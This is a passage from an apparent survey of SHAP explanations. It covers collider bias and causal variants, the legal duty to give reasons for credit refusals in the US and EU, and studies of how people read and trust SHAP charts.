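Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the breakfast example to show how a collider can distort scores. They suppose that 15 per cent of patients have diabetes and that a glucose reading follows the equation

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

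where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast, with an average of 60, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes.

Take a patient with a reading of 125 after a light breakfast, with $C = 30$. Their equation and distributions give these probabilities of diabetes:

| Known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
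| Breakfast | 0.15 |
| Reading | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.81 |

Breakfast adds nothing if it comes first and 0.74 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.37. The reading scores 0.29, so the light breakfast is the more important feature, although a light breakfast alone is no evidence of diabetes. If the patient had eaten a breakfast with $C = 90$ and had the same reading, the probability would be close to zero and breakfast would score −0.04.

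These scores are correct about the prediction, but someone who plotted them might wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Carbohydrates matter to the prediction because knowing what a patient ate helps a doctor interpret a blood sugar reading. Diabetes is the likely reason for a high reading after a light breakfast, whereas a heavy breakfast would explain the reading by itself.

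Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley") keeps the weights of the Shapley formula but changes how it treats the other features. The contribution of feature $X_j$ in the context of a set $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

In cc-Shapley, the feature under study is still observed, but the features in $S$ are set, in Pearl's sense of "do". If a technician typed in a glucose reading, it would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast. Knowing about breakfast would then not help predict diabetes, so breakfast scores 0. Nothing in the example causes breakfast, so setting breakfast has the same effect as observing it, and the glucose reading keeps its score of 0.29. The two scores no longer add up to 0.66, the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so cc-Shapley does not satisfy efficiency.

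In another simulated example, ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index look like a sign of low diabetes risk, even though the index alone predicts a higher risk. This happens because weight accounts for part of a heavy patient's high blood sugar, so that blood sugar is weaker evidence of diabetes. With cc-Shapley, a high index counts towards diabetes.

Scoring each feature on its own would also remove collider bias, but it would miss interactions. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent features that are each 0 or 1, and state that neither has any importance alone. They are mistaken, because their example is the same as the earlier one with two cards, where each card alone is worth 0.25. Model A is a correct example, since neither of its features has a separate effect.

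The correction needs a causal diagram, which the scores can't supply. In 3,000 simulated linear systems, Martin and Haufe recovered the diagrams from data with an algorithm that relies on linear effects and a particular kind of noise. For a real protein dataset, they used a diagram that biologists had already worked out. They say finding a valid diagram usually takes expert knowledge, and that their assumption of no hidden confounders is typically too simple.

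Even with the right diagram, a cc-Shapley score does not show that a feature causes the outcome. The glucose reading scores 0.29 although it is an effect of diabetes. Ad spend in the retention example would also keep some credit, because it predicts renewal when neither usage nor upgrades are held fixed.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Two earlier repairs build causal knowledge into SHAP in different ways. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye and others, 2019) gives up the symmetry axiom so that causes can enter the calculation before their effects, and it credits early causes with whatever they bring about.

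*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still averages over all feature orders but changes the value function. The new function gives the model's average output if someone set the known features in the real world and those changes affected other features. Marginal SHAP changes only the model's inputs, without letting a change in one feature affect the others.

Suppose $x_1$ records whether a customer received a sales call and $x_2$ whether the customer had any contact with the company. Each is 1 for half of all customers, and the two always agree. The model outputs $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. As with the two debt reports, the scores for a customer with both are 0 and 0.5 with marginal SHAP and 0.25 each with conditional SHAP. The scores from the two repairs depend on why the features agree:

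| Why the features agree | Asymmetric scores | Causal scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |

In the first row, making a call also produces contact, so it raises the model's output from 0.5 to 1. With asymmetric scores, the call gets credit for the whole rise because it always comes first in the order. Causal scores average over both orders, which splits the credit. In the last row, making a call would leave contact unchanged, so the call's causal score is zero.

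The data and the model are the same in all three rows, so the analyst cannot use them to determine which row applies. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that computes both kinds of score and requires the user to supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of features are subject to confounding. Asymmetric values can be computed with less causal information. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an analyst who knows of only one feature that causes others can put it first and average over all orders of the rest. If the analyst knows nothing about the causal order, the result is ordinary Shapley values.

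Both methods need a diagram, but their greater limitation is that they still divide up the model's output. The retention model has learned to lower its output as the discount rises, so raising a customer's discount in the real world would lower the prediction. A causal Shapley value would correctly reflect that drop, even though the customer would become slightly more likely to renew. Knowing how the features affect one another doesn't correct what the model has learned about the outcome.

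One could instead score features by how the outcome itself, rather than the model's output, would change if someone set them. In the renewal example, the outcome is whether the customer renews. Martin and Haufe reject this approach for the glucose example because every feature would score zero. Those zeros are correct for a patient who hopes to avoid diabetes by changing that day's breakfast or the number on the test, but they are useless to a doctor making a diagnosis, who needs the reading because diabetes affects it.

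### Conclusions about data in business research

Researchers often use SHAP to learn about customers or firms rather than about a model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME (94 per cent used SHAP). They judged that 42.5 per cent of the papers treated the explanations as evidence about the data. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals. One paper used SHAP scores to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

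To find out when such conclusions hold, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, how strongly they were correlated, and the numbers of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset they searched several kinds of model for the best predictor, then compared its explanations with the process that generated the data.

To test direction, the researchers changed one feature and checked whether its SHAP score moved the same way as the true outcome. This is a fairer test than reading the sign of a single score, which fails even for the tent function. To test strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score and used rank correlation to compare this ranking with one computed from the true process.

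SHAP did well on average in both comparisons, and better than LIME on direction. But on the worst datasets, its correlation for strength dropped to about 0.5. A researcher with one real dataset can't tell from the scores whether that dataset is one of the bad cases.

More accurate models gave better explanations. An increase of 5 percentage points in accuracy was associated with an average rise of 0.104 in SHAP's direction measure, which runs from 0 to 1. But accuracy alone did not ensure good explanations. Wang and colleagues found that the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, could rank features very differently. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Correlation between features worsened the explanations most.

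Such disagreement can be a warning. Across the datasets, agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well the rankings matched the truth. For direction, the correlation was only 0.33. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost no help in judging the rankings, with a correlation of 0.09. Averaging the ten models' scores improved the results for direction but did not eliminate the bad cases.

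These simulations are an easier test for SHAP than much business data would be. The outcome depends only on noise and on features included in the model, so there are no hidden confounders. If product need is missing from the retention data, ten accurate models could all learn that discounts go with lower renewal, and their agreement would make a false causal conclusion look reliable. The simulations also define a feature's true effect as the effect of changing it while the others stay fixed, which excludes effects through a mediator. A good result therefore supports the claim that SHAP can often recover a feature's direct role when the data contain everything that matters, but a researcher has to establish by other means that they do.

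### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study of semiconductor manufacturing in which Senoner and others used SHAP to find production settings related to quality, then checked the findings in the factory. In a study of restaurant survival, Zhang and Luo used SHAP to pick out promising features, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions. In both studies, the evidence of causation comes from the later step rather than from high SHAP scores.

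This is a good defence when tests are cheap and false leads do little harm. An experiment on ad spend would show that it has no effect, and an experiment on discounts would reverse the conclusion drawn from the scores. But testing only corrects mistakes about the features that someone chooses to test. Sales calls increase renewals, yet a company that tested only the three highest-scoring features would never find out. A shortlist is safer if it also draws on what people know about the business, and if a low score doesn't exclude a feature that someone has reason to think matters.

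The follow-up must also address the problem that makes the scores doubtful. Causal forests, like double machine learning, can adjust only for confounders in the data, so applying them to the retention records would not fix the estimate for discounts. Dillon and colleagues advise using some form of randomisation when important confounders are hidden. The company could assign discounts at random, which would break their link with product need. If it can't decide who gets something, it can sometimes encourage a random group of customers to take it up, for instance by email, and estimate the effect by comparing them with the other customers.

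## Scores as reasons for a decision

A refused borrower usually wants to know why the lender turned her down and whether it had good grounds. She may ask for "the reason" when she means either, but a SHAP score can help only with why the lender turned her down. Whether living in a certain postcode makes people more likely to default is a separate question, which an experiment could answer.

### Three senses of "reason"

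Philosophers commonly distinguish three senses of the word "reason". An explanatory reason explains why something happened, as ice on the road explains a crash. A motivating reason is what someone acted on, such as a driver's belief that she was late. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, and good enough normative reasons justify it. Being late may explain why the driver went at twice the speed limit, and she acted on it, but it didn't justify her speed.

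Suppose a lender gives points for three features and refuses anyone with a total below 50. The model is additive, so each feature's marginal SHAP score is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it.

| Feature | Her points | Average of all applicants | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | −2 |
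| Total | 37 | 60 | −23 |

Postcode has by far the largest score, and it does help to explain the refusal. With average points for her postcode and no other change, she would have had 52 and got the loan. Average points for both debt and income would have taken her only to 45. (If the features interacted, the lender would have to run the model again to find out.)

It is less clear that the lender acted on her postcode. A points table has no aims, so the agent is the lender, which acted on her total of 37 and a cutoff of 50. Perhaps nobody there looked at her address. If the lender computed the SHAP scores after the decision, for the refusal letter, nobody could have acted on them. But if an employee saw the scores before deciding and turned her down because of the postcode score, then postcode was the employee's reason, even if the scores were wrong.

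Someone who defends the refusal by pointing to the score needs four premises:

1. Postcode has the largest SHAP score.
2. The feature with the largest score did most to put her total below the average.
3. The lender refused her because her total was too low.
4. Living in that postcode is a good ground for refusing a loan.

The first three premises support the claim that postcode was the main reason in the explanatory sense. The refusal is right only if the fourth is also true, and the calculation doesn't test that. The score would be −15 whether the postcode predicted default well, training had picked up a chance pattern in the old loan data, or a clerk had typed in the wrong address. Because of the efficiency property, SHAP gives a complete breakdown of every prediction, including mistaken ones. To defend the fourth premise, the lender would need evidence about defaults in that postcode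 and an argument that it is fair to hold her neighbours' record against her.

### Contrasts and shares

Besides raising the mathematical objections described earlier, Kumar and colleagues spend half of their paper on what people want from an explanation. They take three purposes from the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas: to respect the person, to show her how to get a different result, and to let people debate whether the model's rules are justifiable. They argue that Shapley values are not naturally suited to any of the three.

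For the first purpose, Kumar and colleagues rely on a review by Miller of how people explain things to each other. People ask "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that could have happened but didn't. In SHAP, Q is always the baseline. The scores in the table explain why the applicant got 37 points rather than 60, but she wanted to know why she was refused a loan, which required only 50 points. Kumar and colleagues add that the baseline is an average and may not be a possible outcome. In the earlier example of the two cards, the baseline is 0.25, but the model only outputs 0 or 1.

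Using a different reference population partly fixes this. Suppose applicants who only just got a loan averaged 10 points for postcode, 20 for debt and 20 for income. Relative to them, the refused applicant's scores are −5 for postcode, −8 for debt and 0 for income, so debt becomes the main reason for the refusal. That answers her question better. Readers therefore can't tell which question a list of scores answers unless they know the baseline.

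People are also selective about which contrasts they mention, whereas a Shapley value averages over all of them. Kumar and colleagues quote an example about beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have either of two mutations. When asked why a beetle has long wings, people should prefer to mention the temperature, because every long-winged beetle needs it and neither mutation is necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference "fundamentally at odds" with dividing the result among all three factors.

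The conflict arises for some beetles but not others. Take as the baseline a beetle without either mutation or the right temperature. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, the Shapley formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the preferred answer, the temperature, scores highest. For a beetle at the right temperature with only one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, so the scores don't favor either. Shapley values can match what people choose to mention, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

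On the second purpose, Kumar and colleagues use a curve much like the earlier tent function. They add that the scores wouldn't show what to change even if the baseline were a desirable case. Each score averages over many changes, and changing only that input to its value in the desirable case is just one of them.

Their third purpose is closest to the normative sense of "reason". They list things a data scientist might want to know before accepting a model, such as whether the data for some feature contain an error, whether the model relies on an accident of its training data, and whether it has inappropriate biases. They accept that SHAP can prompt an investigation that answers these questions, but doubt that it answers any of them directly. For example, an auditor who sees the −15 for postcode knows what to investigate, but still has to investigate it.

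### Accounts of the process and rationalisations

Sheh (2026) raised a similar worry in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a February 2026 talk to a group of American insurance regulators. Sheh divided explanations by their source. An introspective explanation is meant to reflect how the decision was actually made, though it may be incomplete or imprecise. A post-hoc rationalisation only has to be consistent with what the system did. Someone who orders Ray a pizza might say that pizza was on special, that Ray enjoyed one yesterday, or that he had pasta yesterday and might like a change. All three fit the order, and an outsider usually can't tell which, if any, was the real reason.

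Sheh classes SHAP as a rationalisation because it doesn't look inside the model, and calls it "a way of poking the box" to form a theory of what is inside. He also classes it as a "justification", but he uses that word for an explanation that holds for a single decision and doesn't generalise, whether or not the decision was right.

The pizza comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because an exact SHAP score is at least true as an average, while a made-up excuse can be false about the order. In the points table, the −15 also corresponds to a real step, since the lender's program looked up the postcode and added 5 points where the average applicant gets 20. A neural network with the same outputs might contain no such step. Sheh asks his audience whether their opinion of a SHAP chart would change if they learned it came from a different kind of model than they had been told. It should change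 if they were reading the chart as an account of how the model reached its decision.

*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* calls this complaint the "rationalization objection" and replies that post-hoc methods work like idealised models in science, which also misrepresent the things they describe. A physicist who ignores friction still learns something about a sliding block. This is a good reply for engineers, who can find out what SHAP leaves out and allow for it. But a borrower who receives four words in a letter, unlike the physicist, doesn't know what the lender's calculation ignored.

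*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, claims that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. This is plausible because a doctor also has other grounds for a decision, such as an examination and test results. If a score points to kidney function, she can weigh the evidence about the patient's kidneys herself and use it to justify her decision. But a lender that refuses everyone whose total is below 50 may have no other grounds for refusing them.

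### The ranked list in a notice of refusal

Defenders of SHAP argue that critics hold it to a standard that ordinary credit scoring never had to meet. American lenders have long had to tell applicants why they were refused credit, and they do so with a short list of factors. Nobody expected the list to describe the mechanism behind a refusal or to prove that the refusal was fair.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which fills in the details, require a lender to give the "principal reason(s)" for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length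 of residence" is enough. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to choose the factors. A lender may list those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who just passed. For a points table, both methods rank factors by marginal SHAP score, but from different baselines. The refused applicant's list would therefore start with postcode under one method and with debt under the other.

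A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires something even closer to SHAP's output. If a credit score played a part in the refusal, the lender must disclose the "key factors" that hurt the score. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the definition, which lists these factors in order of their effect on the score.

So the defence succeeds for additive models, where SHAP does what lenders were already doing. It is weaker for models with interactions, because a postcode in such a model has no points of its own to compare with an average. The interpretation accepts other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but these models have no points table whose results SHAP's could be compared with.

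Two of its conditions could cause problems for a lender that copied the reasons in its notices from SHAP. The first is that the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. A notice based on conditional SHAP can break this rule, since conditional SHAP gave half the credit to a debt report that the model ignored. The second is that the lender must not leave out any principal reason. A notice based on either version of SHAP can break this rule, because a feature can score zero even though changing it would reverse the output, as in the earlier model $x_1 - 2x_1x_2$.

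The rules also cover decisions in which a person takes part. If an employee makes the decision, the reasons must be factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed. If an applicant passes the automated stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. Even an accurate SHAP breakdown of the model would be the wrong thing to send, because the law here requires the reasons the decision-maker acted on.

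### Complex algorithms under American law

Two CFPB circulars stated that lenders must give reasons for adverse credit decisions even when they use complex models. One of them, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying that its model is too opaque to understand. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders would have to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

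The 2023 circular was about vague reasons. If a lender rejected an applicant because of how its model treated her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason, even if the lender thought that the profession mattered because of future income. By the same reasoning, a lender whose model lowered an applicant's score because of her postcode would have had to name her location, not a milder, related reason from the standard form.

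The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its notice of withdrawal, the CFPB (2025) argued that agencies should impose binding duties on the public only through regulations, and on particular parties through individual cases. But it had never claimed that the circulars created duties, and had described the 2023 one as a statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements. ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the explicit warning about post-hoc methods, but a lender still sends an inaccurate notice if its SHAP scores pick out the wrong factor.

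SHAP scores can therefore meet the American duty if they identify the right factors, and the lender bears the risk that they don't. The lender can check the scores by changing the listed factors, and some unlisted ones, and rerunning the model.

A more recent change affects whether postcode is a lawful ground at all. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes "disparate impact" from Regulation B. Disparate impact is liability for neutral criteria that hit one group harder, even without intent to discriminate. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a protected group. None of the three core changes the article lists concerns the notice of reasons.

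The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It doesn't change state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which still allows disparate-impact claims about home loans (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The rule may not last, because two civil-rights and community-development groups challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the groups, announced the lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

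Suppose the lender's points table deducts points for postcodes where mostly Black families live, though nobody intended that. In June 2026, an applicant for a car loan could have argued that Regulation B forbade this. By August she could no longer make that argument, though her SHAP score for postcode would have been −15 in both months.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk.

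The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must provide it even if the operation is complex. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs her interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

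The Court did not rule on SHAP. A list of scores alone would probably not satisfy the duty, because it shows how much each item of data counted but not the principles by which it counted. For a points table, the scores together with the points would come close. For an opaque model, the Court's own suggestion is more promising: a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, the company could run the model again with a different postcode and tell the person, "With an average postcode you would have had 52 points."

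Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the data protection right, this right also covers decisions in which an employee takes part, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

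SHAP scores could help to identify the main elements of the decision. They can't describe the system's role in it, because that depends on whether the lender automatically refused an application at 37 points or allowed an employee to overrule the output, even if the employee seldom did.

Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations of this kind can deliver what Article 86 promises for complex models, because they proved that SHAP scores can leave the set of possible models as complex as before. Their objection is strongest if a "meaningful" explanation must let the applicant check how the lender treats other people. But the Article's wording is about one decision, and courts will have to settle how much the Article requires.

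A refused borrower can probably rely on Article 86 only from December 2027. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Credit scoring is in the group with the earlier date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them appear to be among those postponed.

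### What a person could dispute

Both European rights are meant to help people challenge decisions. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls a decision contestable if the person affected can examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point of disagreement and base a challenge on that point. He argues that SHAP can't support this, because someone who challenges a SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model.

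How far he is right depends on what the refused applicant wants to dispute.

| Her objection | What the SHAP score offers | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't live there." | It directs her to the wrong entry | Proof of address |
| "You compared me with the wrong people." | Nothing, unless the lender states the baseline | Scores from another baseline |
| "My postcode didn't make the difference." | Weak evidence if features interact | The model's output with another postcode |
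| "Postcode isn't a fair ground." | A sign that postcode mattered | Evidence about defaults, and a legal or moral argument |

Scores are most useful for the first objection. The 2022 circular listed correcting mistakes as one purpose of the American notices, and a ranked list is a good guide to which entries to check. Leonelli's criticism fits the second objection best. If the applicant persuades the lender to use applicants who just passed as the baseline, only the explanation changes. Her scores become −5, −8 and 0, but her total is still 37 and she still has no loan.

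Exact SHAP scores follow from the model's outputs by a fixed formula, so Leonelli overstates the point when he writes that SHAP explanations have "no formal relationship" to the model. A lender that reports a false score is making a false claim about its model, and anyone with access to the model can prove it. The applicant rarely has that access, so in practice she has to trust what the lender reports.

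Some unfairness doesn't show up in one person's scores. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Both get loans, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other. Neither would see anything odd in her own explanation or have a refusal to appeal. Only someone who can compare the two explanations, such as an auditor, could object. Even an auditor can't rely on the scores alone, because a model's owner can make them look harmless even when the model is harmful.

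Leonelli would build the reasoning into the system before it makes any decision. In his proposed "Glassbox" design, a language model reads the documents in a case, but the conclusion comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts with stated probabilities for how each depends on others. In a claim for welfare benefits, the facts would include employment, income and residency. A claimant could object to a particular link or probability, and a successful objection would change the calculation that decides her case.

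This would not guarantee good reasons, since experts can write an unfair assumption into a diagram too, but people could see the assumption and challenge it. The design is still a proposal. Leonelli says its most uncertain part is translating ordinary language into the network's variables. If the language model misread a claimant's documents, the claimant would again face an opaque step. A lender whose model has three features needs none of this. It can publish its points table, and the applicant can ask why her postcode is worth only 5 points.

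## How people read SHAP scores

Even people who build models for a living misread SHAP charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Five had SHAP charts of an opaque tree model, and the other six had the built-in charts of an additive model with almost the same accuracy. Everyone also got a printed tutorial.

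The researchers planted six kinds of problem in the task. In one, they replaced the real age of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, which is one way of filling in missing values. This made predicted income spike at 38, but only four of the eleven participants noticed anything wrong. One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test, saw that the result matched the chart, and concluded "All's good!" The chart accurately described the model, which had learned the planted error, but the user mistook that accuracy for a sign that the data were sound.

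The eleven participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. They did best on two problems they could judge from general experience: whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and whether explanations of 20 errors were enough to improve it. They found the other four problems in 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

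The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, it rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but did not differ reliably from the others in how ready they thought it was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably.

People with the additive model's charts answered factual questions about their charts more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP charts. But some users of each tool trusted it too much, so a readable model alone did not prevent overtrust.

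### A comparison with no charts

The 2020 study had no group without charts, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better without them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 people with machine-learning experience five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data, such as what it had predicted for one person and which change would raise that prediction above $50,000. Of the participants, 25 got SHAP charts, 24 got charts from an additive model, 45 got interactive tools, and the remaining 25 got an ordinary programming notebook instead.

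People with static charts spent a fifth as long on the questions as the notebook group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem, and people found them harder work. The researchers explain this by saying that people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and they can quickly find one in a chart.

The 17 per cent figure combines SHAP with the additive model's charts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SHAP. The notebook group could also open hints, one of which contained a chart explaining an individual prediction, and follow a link to software that produces such explanations. The experiment therefore compares charts that people receive at the start with information they have to look for. Having to look for it may have made the notebook group think harder.

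### Whether people like the scores

Studies of explanations variously measure whether people like an explanation, trust the model more, can predict what the model will do, or make better decisions. SHAP does best on how much people like the explanation.

In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, praising the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. One clinician did not know what a SHAP value was, but a brief explanation usually cleared up such confusion. Another was pleased that the chart put NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, where a cardiologist would expect it. Such agreement is reassuring, but a chart can match a doctor's expectations even if the doctor doesn't understand the scores.

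SHAP also did well in a University of Pavia thesis by Orlowska, who showed clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients should go home or stay in hospital. The clinicians found SHAP easier to understand and more helpful than a decision-tree explanation, and it took them less effort.

Experts who considered SHAP as an explanation under European data protection law were more divided. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), one participant said it made the model understandable, while others called the chart "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought it might mislead. They saw some use for it in disputes, because customers would "know where to further inquire".

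Some of these preferences may concern the presentation more than the scores. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler score computed by removing one feature at a time, in experiments with the general public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. After the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text.

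Putting SHAP scores into sentences might therefore help. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) does this and asks participants which of two explanations they understood better. Their answers show which explanation seemed clearer, but someone can find an explanation clear and still misread it.

Clinical papers often have even less evidence about how people read SHAP scores. For *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with average ratings from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper warns against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) also uses SHAP, but acknowledges that nobody checked how clinicians understand or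 use the scores.

### Whether people trust the model when they should

More trust in a model is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), an overview, uses the term "trust calibration" for knowing when to trust a model and when not to.

The clinicians in Orlowska's study seem to have relied on the system more than its accuracy justified. They followed it in 86 per cent of cases, though only half of its predictions were correct. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians followed a wrong prediction in at least 36 of every 100. These figures don't isolate the effect of SHAP scores, because the clinicians also saw the decision trees and might have followed the system just as often with no explanation.

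Ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how much people rely on it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors prescribed for patients with sepsis and then rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainees gave an average rating of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings were not more likely to follow the system's suggestions.

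People can also find an explanation useful without trusting it. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), one participant called an explanation "very helpful" but hard to trust without knowing how the AI worked. Eight participants described feature-based explanations as helpful, compared with twelve for rules and six for counterfactuals.

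### Whether people can predict the model

A direct way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them what it will do in a new case. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, did this with 127 volunteers and a simple AI system. They compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which give the cause of a decision, but did not test SHAP. People who saw counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions more accurately than people who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than people who saw causal explanations. People still found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted them more, so satisfaction ratings alone would have suggested a difference in understanding that the prediction test did not find.

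*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) included feature importance scores in a similar comparison. Participants saw no explanation, importance scores, a counterfactual with a single changed value (such as an income of 35,000), or a counterfactual with a range of values (such as any income from 34,000 to 40,000). Only the ranges reliably improved both participants' understanding of the model and the trust they showed in their behaviour. One reason may be that a range describes many cases at once, whereas an importance score doesn't show what happens when the feature changes.

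### Whether people decide better

Explanations could improve decisions simply by making people pay more attention. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes a large experiment that included a "placebo explanation" to control for this. Feature attributions helped people marginally with the task, and in some cases led to worse decisions.

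The Feedzai test described earlier also found no reliable effect on accuracy, and too few professional fraud analysts took part to show whether SHAP helps experts. In medicine, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions, write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood".

SHAP may help most when readers can check it against what they already know. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of lay users, compared the feature ranking with their own judgement, especially when they needed to verify a decision. This comparison can expose a model that relies on something absurd, such as a patient's record number. But it can also mislead, because a model can predict well using patterns that contradict medical knowledge.

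Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. Age and smoking both raised the risk of kidney disease, smoking by way of high blood pressure. The model predicted well, but its SHAP scores ranked smoking last and showed risk falling with age. Smoking ranked last because blood pressure already carried most of the information about it. Risk fell with age because older people are often in hospital for other reasons, so a younger patient there is more likely to have kidney disease. A doctor who rejected the model because of its age scores would be rejecting a real pattern in that hospital.

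### Scores that people read as causes

In the same simulation, an insulin prescription was the strongest predictor of kidney disease, because diabetes causes both and the model had no record of diabetes. Someone who read the SHAP scores as causes might advise patients to stop taking insulin, which would be dangerous.

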